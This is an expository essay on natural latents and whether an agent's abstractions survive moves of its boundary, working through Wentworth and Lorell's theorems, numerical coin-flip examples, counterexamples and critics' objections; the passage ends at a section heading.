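Two people can agree about everything they expect to observe and still explain it with different hidden variables. Suppose Alice thinks a coin has a fixed bias, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. Bob instead imagines an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. For each flip he draws a ball at random, reads red as heads and white as tails, and puts the ball back with another of the same colour. By a standard result, Alice and Bob give the same probability to every sequence of flips, so no experiment with the coin could favour one over the other.

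The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous. If models with the same predictions can differ so much inside, a summary that looks natural in one may have no counterpart in the other. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. They assume that Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of some observations and on how to divide these into two parts, X₁ and X₂. The division between the parts can be an agent's boundary, so their answer bears on what happens when that boundary is moved.

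### Mediation and redundancy

As before, a latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if the parts are independent once we know it. If this holds only approximately, the error is the information that the parts still share when we know Λ:

ε_med = I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

Alice's bias satisfies mediation exactly for any two groups of flips. So does the state of Bob's urn at the dividing line, because the earlier flips affect the later ones only through the balls in the urn.

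A variable R satisfies redundancy if we can work it out from either part alone:

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1

In the approximate version, each part may leave a little uncertainty about R:

H(R|X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(R|X₂) ≤ ε_red

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that low entropy in this sense may not imply other senses of "approximately determined". It does imply the most obvious one when R is discrete, since by a standard inequality the best guess at R from X₁ is wrong with probability at most ε_red/2.

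Either condition is easy to meet alone. A complete list of the observations satisfies mediation, and a constant satisfies redundancy. A natural latent has to satisfy both, so it must contain everything the parts have in common and nothing that one of them lacks. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is roughly a natural latent for two well-separated regions of the gas, since we can measure it in either region and collisions destroy any other correlation between them.

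Many systems have no natural latent. Suppose two newspapers each print the correct score of a match and their own rough estimate of the crowd's size. The score satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because both estimates depend on the real size of the crowd. If we add the real size to the latent variable, we get mediation but lose redundancy, because neither newspaper gives the exact number.

### Any mediator determines any redundant variable

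The main theorem in *Natural Latents* is that if Λ satisfies mediation and R satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines R:

H(R|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell prove it by combining causal diagrams, but a proof with entropies is shorter. We start by splitting our uncertainty about R into what would remain if we also saw X₁, and what X₁ would remove:

H(R|Λ) = H(R|Λ,X₁) + I(R;X₁|Λ)

The remaining uncertainty is at most H(R|X₁), because knowing Λ as well can't make us less certain on average. To limit what X₁ would remove, we add X₂ to the information term, which can only increase it, and split the result:

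I(R;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(R;X₁|Λ,X₂) ≤ ε_med + H(R|X₂)

The last step uses the fact that X₁ can't remove more uncertainty about R than X₂ leaves. Together the two limits give

H(R|Λ) ≤ ε_med + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

which is the theorem.

If Alice's latent variable is natural, it satisfies redundancy, so any mediator Bob uses determines it. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable because, as a mediator, it determines every variable that each part reveals on its own. Two natural latents for the same pair of parts determine each other, so they are the same summary under different labels, up to the errors.

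The theorem also applies to a single model with several possible boundaries. Every cut between X₁ and X₂ is a mediator by definition, so any information recoverable from both ends must be available at every cut between them, regardless of the cut's shape or the sequence of layers it belongs to. In Maria's row, information about the bridge wasn't recoverable from both sides, because nobody on her left knew about it.

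To test this on the source with a steady bit and a fragile bit, let X₁ be the source and X₂ the layer ten steps out. X₁ determines the steady bit exactly, and X₂ leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. By the theorem, no layer between them can leave more than 0.08 bits, and the fifth layer leaves 0.05. The steady bit is also very nearly a mediator, because the fragile bit contributes less than 0.0001 bits to the information X₁ and X₂ share. Wentworth and Lorell describe the same pattern in general terms for Markov chains in which one component of the state persists while the rest is scrambled. Unlike the Telephone Theorem, their result doesn't require an infinite sequence of layers.

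### Why Alice needs both conditions

Wentworth and Lorell show that Alice can't get the same guarantee from any condition weaker than redundancy. Their argument uses two latent variables that Bob is always free to choose.

Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable. It satisfies mediation because once X₁ is known, nothing about it is left to be correlated with X₂. If Alice's latent variable is a function of Bob's whichever one he chooses, it must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. Similarly, if Bob's latent variable always determines Alice's to within ε bits, then X₁ and X₂ must each do so too.

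These two choices place the boundary at opposite extremes. A summary that stays the same at every boundary position must therefore be the same at both.

The argument does not cover cases where Alice knows more about Bob. If she knows that he uses the bias, for instance, she can use the bias to thirty decimal places and still be sure that his latent variable determines hers. Redundancy is necessary only when the guarantee must cover every mediator.

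Exact natural latents are rare. Redundancy requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), the same kind of deterministic constraint as in the Telephone Theorem, and mediation requires the two parts to be independent given this shared value. In a table with the values of X₁ as rows and those of X₂ as columns, the possible combinations must form separate blocks that share no row or column, with the parts independent inside each block. The natural latent is the label of the block. If every combination is possible, the whole table is one block, so the label is a constant and mediates only if the parts are already independent. Nearly every interesting case is therefore approximate, and the size of the errors matters.

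### Moving the line through 1,000 coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error in one example. Carol takes a coin for which every bias is equally likely, flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times and does the same. The first batch determines its own winning side exactly, while the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that side, mostly from coins within about 3 percentage points of fair.

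The bias is a perfect mediator between the batches, so it must determine the winner to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Keeping the errors of the two batches separate in the proof halves this bound to 0.058 bits, because one of those errors is zero. The true value is about 0.04 bits.

The winning side is only a small part of what the batches share. We can see how a fuller summary responds to a change of boundary by drawing a line between the earlier and later flips in a single run of 1,000. The latent variable is now which of ten equal ranges the bias falls in (0 to 10%, 10% to 20% and so on). Before any flips, our uncertainty about the range is 3.32 bits.

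| Flips before and after the line | Standard error of each part's estimate, for a nearly fair coin | Uncertainty about the range given each part (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 0.022 and 0.022 | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 400 and 600 | 0.025 and 0.020 | 0.49 and 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 1 and 999 | 0.5 and 0.016 | 3.05 and 0.31 | 0.01 |

Moving the line by 100 flips hardly changes anything, but moving it to just after the first flip destroys the redundancy, because one flip gives almost no information about the range. The mediation error is tiny there only because a single flip shares just about 0.28 bits with the rest. The latent variable survives moving the line as long as enough evidence remains on both sides.

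It matters that we divide the flips into two parts. If we treated each of the 1,000 flips as a separate part, no single part would reveal the bias, although any 999 together would. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a die in the same way, and recommend grouping its rolls into two halves because their error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows.

The errors in the table are not especially small, even for the even split. The next table shows the errors when we round the bias more or less finely.

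| What the latent variable records | Redundancy error, 500 and 500 (bits) | Mediation error, 500 and 500 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which side the coin favours | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| The bias to the nearest tenth or so | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| The bias to the nearest hundredth or so | 2.8 | almost 0 |

If we round coarsely, the halves still have a lot in common that the latent variable doesn't explain. Rounding more finely requires more precision than 500 flips can give. No level of rounding makes both errors small. With 100 times as many flips, we could make the ranges ten times narrower, but the errors would stay about the same.

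The amount the halves share does grow, from 3.4 bits at 1,000 flips to 6.7 bits at 100,000, so the errors shrink relative to it, though only slowly. Wentworth and Lorell present the die as an intuitive example and don't calculate its errors. The coin's bias is a good summary on either side of the line, but it is a natural latent only to within roughly half a bit.

### Latents that contain noise

Redundancy as defined so far makes the latent variable a function of each part, at least approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell call this a deterministic natural latent. Their earlier work used a weaker version, the stochastic natural latent. It keeps the mediation condition but requires only that, once we know one part, the other adds nothing about the latent variable:

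I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε

Each of the three variables Λ, X₁ and X₂ then mediates between the other two. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, but some stochastic natural latents are not deterministic. For example, we can attach the result of an unrelated die roll to a deterministic natural latent. We can't determine the roll from either part, so redundancy in the strict sense fails, but once we know one part, the other gives no more information about the combined latent.

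One reader gives the example of a bathroom mirror fogging and skin getting goose pimples, which both depend on the temperature. If we can learn as much about the temperature from the mirror as we could from our skin, the temperature is a stochastic natural latent, although we still don't know it to the nearest degree. The deterministic version would be something like "cold enough to fog the mirror". Another reader noted that this works only if fogging and goose pimples start at about the same temperature.

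For the coin, we can use the exact bias without rounding. If we split the flips equally, such as 500 and 500, each part adds half a bit about the bias to what the other gives, whatever the total number of flips. If we split them into 400 and 600, the longer part adds 0.66 bits to what the shorter gives, and the shorter adds 0.37 bits to what the longer gives. With 1 and 999, the longer part adds about 4.1 bits to what the single flip gives.

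The weaker condition gives a weaker guarantee. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell could show only that, once we know Bob's latent variable, Alice's adds no information about the observations. Her variable may still contain noise that Bob's doesn't determine. Wentworth and Lorell later called that paper "mediocre" and explained that the stochastic version had attached an "ugly and confusing caveat" to every result.

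### Does a stochastic latent imply a deterministic one?

Researchers can search data for stochastic natural latents fairly easily, by looking for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. It would therefore help to know that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors of similar size. This is easy to prove in the exact case, because the possible combinations must form the blocks described above, and the block's label can serve as the deterministic latent. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case.

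That August they announced their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that the deterministic latent's errors need be at most about nine times those of the stochastic latent. The proof first replaces Λ with a new variable sampled from Λ's distribution given X₂. The new variable depends on X₁ only through X₂, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The proof then improves on this variable by choosing a latent for which no error can be reduced without increasing another. If two values of that latent are compatible with some of the same observations, they give the same predictions, so we can merge them without loss. Once all such values are merged, the observations determine the latent's value.

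The argument needed a lemma that drawing a fresh value increases the other errors by at most a fixed factor. The lemma was false. Jeremy Gillen raised the problem in discussion, and the participants found counterexamples in which the factor can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose, for example, that an alarm rings on one night in a million, and the dog always barks when it does. The dog also barks on one other night in a million, when the alarm doesn't ring. Let X₁ be whether the alarm rings, X₂ whether the dog barks, and Λ the same as X₁. Mediation is exact, and so is redundancy for the alarm. The only error is in redundancy for the bark. On the two nights in a million when the dog barks, there is one bit of uncertainty about Λ, which averages to 0.000002 bits over all nights.

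Now we replace Λ with a fresh draw based on the dog. On nights when it barks we toss a fair coin, and on all other nights we write "no alarm". On a night without an alarm, the new variable is almost always "no alarm", but learning that the dog barked raises the chance of "alarm" from about one in two million to one in two. For someone who already knows about the alarm, the dog now adds on average about 0.00001 bits of information about the new variable, five times the original error. If both kinds of bark happened one night in a trillion, the factor would be ten, and it keeps rising as they become rarer.

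This refutes the lemma but not the conjecture, because Λ was a good deterministic natural latent before we replaced it. One participant in the discussion spent much of a week looking for counterexamples to the conjecture, partly by hand, and found none. In every case they tried, the best deterministic latent had at most twice the error of the best stochastic one.

Several partial results followed. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if we redraw the latent variable using one part and then the other, the new distribution's distance from the original is at most the sum of the two redundancy errors. This limits the distance, but the original proof needed a limit on the new distribution's errors. Lorell also tested a more general version of the result numerically and found it was false.

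Alfred Harwood, who worked on the problem with Gillen, noted that any latent variable calculated from X₁ and X₂ together has redundancy errors of at most H(X₂|X₁) and H(X₁|X₂). These bounds are helpful when each part nearly determines the other, but not for the coin, where the number of heads in one half leaves about 5.6 bits of uncertainty about the number in the other.

As of October 2026, the exact case is proved, and Wentworth and Lorell claim a proof of the approximate case, published as a "Redux" only two months ago, on 11 August. A note on the withdrawn proof points to the new one, but the correction in the post accompanying *Natural Latents* is out of date and still describes the conjecture as open. The factor of nine belongs to the withdrawn argument, so we shouldn't carry it over.

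The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on any of this, because the final paper assumes a deterministic natural latent. The conjecture does affect how often we can expect to find one.

### When the two models almost agree

Alice and Bob agree exactly on the probabilities of the observations. If they agreed only approximately, natural latents could be extremely sensitive to the difference.

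Suppose two computers each produce a string of a million random bits. Alice is certain that the strings are independent. Bob thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the second computer copied the first. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the distance D from Alice's distribution to Bob's is less than 0.002 bits.

Alice's natural latent is a constant, with no error. Bob's is the shared string if there was copying and a blank if there wasn't. It mediates exactly, and someone who sees only one string has just 0.011 bits of uncertainty about it, because they can't tell whether the string was copied. So Bob's latent is also very good. On average it contains about 1,000 bits, a thousandth of a million, and Alice's constant determines none of them.

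The theorem still holds, because it requires the same distribution for both models. Under Bob's distribution, Alice's constant has a mediation error of about 1,000 bits. So nearly perfect agreement about observations isn't enough to make two natural latents similar.

How serious this is depends on what the summary is for. In 999 cases out of 1,000, Bob's latent variable is blank and he and Alice have nothing to disagree about. But entropy weights a rare possibility by how much information it contains, so an unlikely but very detailed connection can dominate the total. Someone who only wants a summary that is usually right could reasonably ignore such a connection.

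Alice can also protect herself. She could use the rule "the string if the two match, otherwise a blank". By her own probabilities a match is so unlikely that the rule works as well as a constant, and it gives her the same latent variable as Bob. More generally, suppose several distributions might apply, and let K be the one that does. Suppose also that Λ is calculated from the observations by the same rule in each case, and is a natural latent in each with errors of at most ε. Then for any mixture of the distributions,

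H(Λ|X₁) ≤ H(Λ|X₁,K) + H(K) ≤ ε + H(K)

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ,K) + H(K) ≤ ε + H(K)

and likewise for H(Λ|X₂). With two distributions, H(K) can't exceed 1 bit whatever their weights. For the million-bit strings, then, the rule costs Alice and Bob at most about 1 bit, even if they disagree completely about the chance of copying.

A latent variable can also be robust to the weights without even that cost. Take two distributions in which Λ mediates exactly, and suppose a value λ can occur in both. If a is the probability of the first distribution once we know λ, then in the mixture

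P(x₁,x₂|λ) − P(x₁|λ)P(x₂|λ) = a(1 − a) · [P₁(x₁|λ) − P₂(x₁|λ)] · [P₁(x₂|λ) − P₂(x₂|λ)]

Mediation holds only if one of the brackets is zero for all its values, so once we know Λ, the choice of distribution can affect at most one side of the line. The weights enter only through a(1 − a), so if mediation holds for one mixture that gives weight to both distributions, it holds for all such mixtures. Exact redundancy doesn't depend on the weights either, because it concerns only which combinations are possible.

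A drawer contains two kinds of coin, one landing heads 60% of the time and the other 90%. Alice and Bob disagree about how many of each there are. Whatever the proportions, the bias of a coin drawn from the drawer mediates between its early and late flips. "Favours heads" mediates perfectly if all the coins are of one kind, but fails for any mixture, because the kind of coin affects both early and late flips. If the kinds are equally common, the probability of two heads in a row is 58.5%, compared with 56.25% if the flips were independent.

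## Which moves of the boundary change the abstraction?

Every guarantee so far requires that the boundaries be real cuts, that nothing affecting the target enter between them, and that the target and the variables stay the same. Gradual loss over distance and uneven splits of the evidence change a summary by degrees, but a move that breaks one of these conditions can change it completely. Examples with two or three bits are enough to show how.

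### A second decision-maker

Ana orders either soup or salad from a café. Her flatmate Ben collects it and picks up either bread or rice on the way home. All four meals are equally likely. We can draw the agent's boundary around Ana alone, so that the action crossing it is her order, or around Ana and Ben together, so that the action is the meal Ben puts on the table.

| Boundary | Information about Ana's order (bits) | Information about the meal (bits) |
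|---|---|---|
| Ana's order | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's bag | 1 | 2 |

The information about Ana is intact at both boundaries, so there is no difference between them under the Telephone Theorem. But reading the order only narrows the meal down to two possibilities, and looking in the bag shows which one it is. The decision-maker inside the wider boundary is the household instead of Ana.

Similarly, the skid on the icy road added 0.47 bits to what the driver seemed to have done. The number of bits doesn't show whether a choice or an accident added them. If Ben tossed a coin to choose between bread and rice, the table would look the same. To find out whether he is deciding anything, we would have to change his circumstances, perhaps by doubling the price of bread, and see whether he buys more rice.

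Information about Ana's order can also remain after the order has stopped affecting the outcome. Suppose Ben buys only the dish she ordered, but swaps it for the other one if he doesn't want it. If he is equally likely to want soup or salad whatever she ordered, her order doesn't help predict which dish ends up on the table. A record of her order and whether Ben swapped it would determine the dish exactly, but it would also carry her full order to the outer boundary, even though the order makes no difference to what anyone eats.

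An outward move is safe if the outer boundary adds nothing about the target T for someone who has already read the inner one:

I(T; outer | inner) = 0

The abstraction stays the same whenever we can calculate the outer boundary from the inner one, or when the additions are irrelevant to the target. For example, Ben can add a paper napkin of any colour without changing our account of the meal.

### A way round the boundary

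Sometimes a proposed boundary isn't a cut, because information gets around it. Suppose a driver knows whether she will be late, with both answers equally likely. Someone watching her hands and feet can guess the answer correctly nine times in ten, so a boundary at the wheel and pedals carries 0.53 bits of information about the answer. Her phone also sends the answer to the office, which therefore has the whole bit. Information about a source can't increase along a chain of cuts, so the rise from 0.53 to 1 proves that some information reached the office without crossing the boundary.

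For a source S, a proposed boundary B and a distant variable T, the size of the rise has a limit:

I(S;T) ≤ I(S;B) + I(S;T|B)

The last term is the leak, which is zero for a true cut. Here it is 0.47 bits.

A leak doesn't always cause a rise. Take the suit of a playing card again, and suppose the boundary carries only its colour, while the phone reports only whether the suit is hearts or spades. Each gives 1 bit about the suit, so there is no rise, but the leak is a full bit because someone who already knows the colour can work out the exact suit from the phone's report.

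A path around the boundary can also run through the past. If the driver and a colleague agreed last night to meet at nine, they both know the meeting time this morning although they haven't communicated today. A boundary around the driver's body this morning is therefore a cut only if it includes her state at the start of the morning, just as the closed box needed a record of its contents when it was closed.

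Critch, who studies the boundaries of living systems, measures leaks in both directions in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He divides the world at each moment into the interior V, the environment E and two parts of the boundary. The active part A is mainly under the interior's control, and the passive part P is mainly under the environment's. With primes for the next moment, the leaks at each step are

infiltration: I(V′,A′; E | V,A,P)

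exfiltration: I(P′,E′; V | A,P,E)

If infiltration is zero, we can predict the system's next step from its own state, including its perceptions, as well as we could if we also knew everything about its surroundings. If infiltration and exfiltration are both zero at every step, the boundary is perfect.

Critch leaves open how to combine the leaks from each step, for example by taking their average or their maximum, and the choice can matter a great deal. A boundary that leaks 1 bit on one step in a thousand, and nothing on the others, has an average leak of 0.001 bits and a maximum of 1 bit. Judged by its average leak, a person's skull would count as an excellent boundary even if they once fractured it by dropping a heavy weight on their own head.

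Living boundaries also open and close. In Critch's example, two paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, open up to each other to exchange DNA. He doesn't regard this as a violation if each cell opens as part of its own decision rule. But while the cells are open, their membranes are not a cut, and any summary that relies on their being one may fail.

*Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) measures separation at each point in space as a density from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete conditional independence between inside and outside. In this account, an organism can make inferences about its surroundings only where the density is below 1. Under the Telephone Theorem, by contrast, a perfect cut can pass on any amount of information, provided that all of it is present at the cut.

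### Information that no single channel carries

Suppose two wires leave a house that contains a secret bit s. One wire carries a random bit r. The other carries s ⊕ r, which is 1 if s and r differ and 0 if they match. Someone who taps only one wire sees a fair coin toss, whatever the secret is. Someone who taps both can combine the bits to recover s. So expanding the boundary from one wire to both increases the information inside it about the secret from 0 bits to 1.

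A boundary around one wire isn't a cut, because the other wire goes round it. But the obvious check for leaks would miss this. If we tested the second wire by itself, we would find no information about s and might conclude that it was harmless. The leak appears only when we ask what the second wire adds for someone who has already read the first:

I(s; second wire | first wire) = 1 bit

With more wires, the boundary can expand many times with no sign that a later move will reveal the secret. Suppose 99 wires carry random bits and the hundredth carries the result of combining the secret s with all of them. If the boundary takes in the wires one at a time, the wires inside it give no information about s until the hundredth is included, at which point they determine s completely.

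Information theorists call this kind of information synergistic. Chan and colleagues describe partial information decomposition, which splits what two variables reveal about a third into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Researchers have proposed many measures of the redundant part, partly because of a proof that no measure can have all the properties they wanted. Wentworth told Chan and colleagues that he doesn't find the decomposition useful, because it deals with small systems, for which he doesn't expect a satisfactory measure of redundancy to exist.

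The wires are also a problem for his own resampling procedure. If we count s as a variable alongside the two wires, we can restore any one of the three from the other two. Resampling one variable at a time therefore preserves all the information, even though no variable alone gives any information about another. Resampling two at a time loses the information.

Noise is some reason to expect this failure to be rare over long distances. Suppose we send one bit down ten wires, each of which flips what it carries one time in ten. If every wire carries a copy, a majority vote recovers almost the whole bit, but if we split the bit so that all ten wires are needed, less than 0.01 bits get through. The exceptions are mostly devices that correct their own errors, such as phones and computers, where we may learn nothing from a boundary drawn around most of the channels.

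### A new target

Moving the boundary can also change which distant target we are asking about. Suppose a sealed letter travels unchanged from a pillar box to a van to a sorting office. If the target is the town it will reach, the summary at every layer is the address, whereas the summary is mostly the text inside if we are asking how the recipient will feel after reading it. Moving the boundary from the van to the sorting office affects neither summary, but changing the target may make the summary we have useless.

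Some changes of target are safe. Suppose the new target T′ depends on the system only through the old target T. Then for any layer Y,

P(T′|Y) = Σ P(T′|T) · P(T|Y), summed over the possible values of T

so a summary that gives the right odds for T also gives the right odds for T′. If the delivery day depends only on the town, the address is enough to predict it. We can also prepare for several targets by keeping everything relevant to any of them, at the price of a larger summary.

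Even an unusual target may not require a new summary. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, asked Wentworth about someone who cares only where one particle of a gas will be. Wentworth answered that pressure, temperature and volume are still the right summary, since collisions soon destroy any other useful information. If the person cares only about the tenth significant bit of the particle's position, even these three don't help, so the best summary is empty.

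Soto objected that knowing the pressure doesn't help locate the particle. That objection is compatible with Wentworth's answer, because a sufficient statistic needn't be informative. If nothing can predict the target, every summary is sufficient for it, so pressure being sufficient is no evidence that pressure is a natural thing to track.

### New variables for the same system

Redefining the variables disrupts the abstraction more than any change of layer does. Suppose the midpoint of two particles on a line is 10 cm to the left or right of a mark, and their separation x₁ − x₂ is 2 cm or −2 cm, with all four combinations equally likely.

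| Midpoint (cm) | Separation (cm) | x₁ (cm) | x₂ (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 10 | −2 | 9 | 11 |
| −10 | 2 | −9 | −11 |
| −10 | −2 | −11 | −9 |

If we describe the system by the two positions, each determines the other, so they share 2 bits of information. The midpoint and the separation, which also describe the system, are independent and share none. Both descriptions have an exact natural latent, which is the complete state of the system for the positions and a constant for the midpoint and separation.

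Chan and colleagues use a pair of particles like this to argue that every definition of natural abstraction proposed up to 2023 depends on the choice of variables. Physicists often use both descriptions, and the definitions give no way to tell which is right. Cruder changes to the variables can also change the abstraction. Adding a copy of a variable makes its information redundant, and merging two variables hides whatever they share.

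Wentworth replied that the local structure of the physical world strongly favours one way of dividing it up. He thinks it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five patches of space and time that are far apart, partly because the senses of an evolving agent don't generally deliver the world in that form. We can still describe each patch in many ways, but he regards that freedom as harmless. The mathematics supports him on this point. If g and h are one-to-one functions, then

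I(g(X₁); h(X₂)) = I(X₁; X₂)

and any latent variable that satisfied mediation and redundancy before the change still does so afterwards.

One critic remained tentatively sceptical. A physicist might reasonably describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, so that every new variable depends on all the particles. It is also unclear whether local changes stay local when combined. For example, swapping two neighbouring variables involves only two places, but a thousand successive swaps can move a variable a thousand places.

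Wentworth has a good answer to the centre-of-mass example, at least when the centre of mass is a result and not a starting point. Astronomers can start with local variables, the states of small patches of a star, and arrive at its centre of mass as part of the summary. In the table, too, the midpoint is part of what the two positions share. The separation is a harder case for him, because a driver sees the gap to the lorry ahead directly, and the gap belongs to neither vehicle. This shows that an agent doesn't always sense only one object at a time, though the two vehicles are close together, so it isn't an example of the distant mixing that he rules out.

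Locality is therefore a reasonable guide to choosing variables, but nobody has proved it as a theorem. It helps least with agents that have no physical outline, such as the genes and algorithms in *Boundaries vs Frames*. Social boundaries raise a similar difficulty, since a list of particles poorly describes, for example, what a doctor may tell a patient's employer.

### Do different observers share abstractions?

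If summaries depend on targets and variables, they may also depend on the observer. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that two minds share an abstraction almost entirely because the minds are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and somebody who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one. A program with unlimited memory can store a separate instruction for every situation, while one that has to be short must group situations together.

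Goals seem to matter as well, as a game in the essay illustrates. A program sees a 6 by 6 grid of black and white squares, moves a cursor around it and can flip the colour of the square under the cursor. In one version, the program scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. In another, it scores a point for every black square in the central 4 by 4 block and every white square around the rim. Both programs have the same senses and the same need to be short, but the first would presumably learn "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "centre" and "rim". Each half contains 8 central squares and 10 rim squares, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim.

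The essay warns that after we allow for all these differences, the natural abstraction hypothesis may mean only that identical systems form identical abstractions. Of these exceptions, Wentworth accepts only that the systems need mostly the same environment. He thinks different senses only raise the level of ability that agents need before they converge. People, for example, found uses for infrared and radio waves without being able to see them. He also thinks different goals and limits shouldn't matter, as long as they reward general-purpose abilities and the agents acquire those abilities. If such agents failed to converge, he would count it as one of the clearest refutations of his hypothesis.

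He expects weaker agents to use different subsets of one discrete set of abstractions. He says an agent could manage without that set but might need exponentially more computation or data. This makes the hypothesis nontrivial, but also hard to test on any agent that lacks general ability.

Wentworth conceded more in the conversation with Soto, where he agreed that an agent can track only the differences it can observe, so agents with different senses may start with different summaries. But he argued that some goals push agents towards the same broad set of summaries. For example, a player who learns how to win a game only near the end does well to gather resources and learn concepts that would be useful under many possible rules. Soto accepted that agents can also extend their senses, for instance by building a thermal camera, but he thought the important question was how much convergence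 this produces in practice.

Wentworth's theory relies on noise to destroy detail, but the grid game has no noise between the program and the things it scores. The program sees every square perfectly, so only its goal can determine which details a summary keeps. One reader suggested putting both programs on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, which would make all four concepts useful for it to learn.

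In a gas, detail is lost so fast that the observer's precision hardly matters. Suppose each collision multiplies an error in a molecule's position by 100. An observer whose instruments are accurate to 20 more decimal places than another's can then follow the molecules through only ten more collisions. In ordinary air, these take one or two billionths of a second, after which both observers can only describe the gas by properties like temperature and pressure. *Abstractions are not Natural* includes a similar suggestion about goals from Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations. He proposed that small changes in goals might change the abstractions only slightly, and that a large change in the abstractions might require exponentially different goals.

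In other systems, the details persist. The number plates in a traffic jam will be legible for years, so a driver and a parking inspector can keep using quite different summaries of the same jam. How much observers agree therefore depends on the system as well as on the observers.

Dependence on the observer is a greater problem when we compare agents than when we move one agent's boundary. Moving the driver's boundary from the eye to the optic nerve changes neither the driver's goals nor the part of the brain that chooses the next move. But a wider boundary can add a sense. A car with automatic braking has a radar that the driver's body lacks, so "body and car" may respond to a lorry in fog that the driver never sees.

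### Information that nobody can use

All the tests so far assume a reader who can work out anything the data imply, so they don't measure how hard that work can be. For example, when 3ˣ is divided by 7, the remainders for x from 1 to 6 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Each remainder comes from exactly one x, so no information about x is lost. With a suitable prime several hundred digits long in place of 7 and a suitable base in place of 3, a laptop can still calculate the remainder quickly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover x from it.

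A function like this is a candidate for what cryptographers call a one-way permutation, which is one-to-one and easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. (Nobody has proved that any function qualifies.) For such a function f,

I(X; f(X)) = H(X)

so X and f(X) contain exactly the same information. By the definition of "the same abstraction" that we have been using, they differ only in their labels, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. But Chan and colleagues point out that f(X) is no practical help to somebody who wants to know X. They conclude that information theory alone can't express the claim that different minds learn recognisably similar concepts, because it ignores how hard it is to translate between them.

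The same thing can happen at an agent's boundary. Suppose the office sends the driver's phone a message encrypted with a public key. The signal at the antenna contains the same information as the readable text on the screen, because only one message could have produced that signal. Boundaries drawn at the antenna and at the screen are therefore equivalent in theory, but only the phone has the private key needed to decrypt the signal, so someone who taps it has no practical way to read the message.

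Usable information can therefore increase along a chain, from almost nothing at the antenna to everything at the screen. The proof of the Telephone Theorem starts from the fact that information never increases, so it doesn't apply to usable information. In a milder example, the light reaching a driver's eye may contain enough information to tell whether the lorry's brake lights are on, but the brain has to do a lot of processing to extract the answer.

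Wentworth fully agreed with this criticism and said in 2023 that representation had become his main concern. Chan and colleagues mention a version of information theory that accounts for computational limits. They think the existing results might mostly carry over to it, but might also need important changes.

Limits on computation may even help Wentworth's case. A gas that obeyed Newton's laws exactly would lose no information in the strict sense, but nobody could compute the earlier state of a mole of molecules from a snapshot. Observers with limited computing power would still describe the gas by its temperature and pressure, and a theory of usable information could explain why without appealing to noise.

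### A checklist for moving the boundary

From the failures, we can derive conditions under which some part of the description stays the same. Most of the proved conditions take only a line or two of algebra once we have fixed the variables and their probabilities. The less certain ones concern whether the world and the agents in it satisfy the proofs' assumptions.

The guarantee that every cut contains a summary recoverable from both ends holds when two agents agree on one set of probabilities. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes what goes wrong when they agree only approximately, as Alice and Bob did about the copied strings.

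The other is about summaries that contain noise. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) returns to the step that failed in the earlier proof, where we replace a latent variable with a fresh draw based on one of the parts. It shows that the new variable still approximately satisfies mediation and redundancy if we measure the errors by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Unlike the D we have used so far, this measure treats the two distributions symmetrically.

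| Condition | What survives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Both boundaries are cuts on one chain, and the one nearer the target adds nothing about it to the other | The odds for the target | Proved. If it adds c bits, the odds differ by at most 0.59√c on average |
| The leak round the boundary is at most ε bits | The limit on distant information about the source, to within ε bits | Proved |
| Both ends of a chain reveal the summary almost completely | The summary, at every cut between them | Proved, for one agreed set of probabilities |
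| The new target depends on the system only through the old one | The old summary's usefulness | Proved |
| We relabel each part separately, one-to-one | Shared information, mediation and redundancy | Proved |
| We replace a noisy latent variable with a fresh draw from one part | Mediation and redundancy, approximately | Proof announced in 2025, for Jensen-Shannon errors only |
| Physical locality settles which variables to use | The division into parts | Plausible but disputed |
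| The system destroys fine detail quickly | The summary, for observers with different senses or goals | Plausible, with good examples but no general theorem |
| Readers can decode every layer at a reasonable cost | The practical value of equal information | Plausible for averages such as temperature, but can fail for encrypted signals |

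## Do values, strategies and agency itself depend on the boundary?

The conditions above concern the information that a reading at one boundary gives about a distant target. An agent model also includes a value for each situation the agent may face, a ranking of the agent's strategies, and a specification of which part of the world is the agent. All of these can change when the boundary moves, which seems to count against Wentworth's claim.

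### A camera that loses colour

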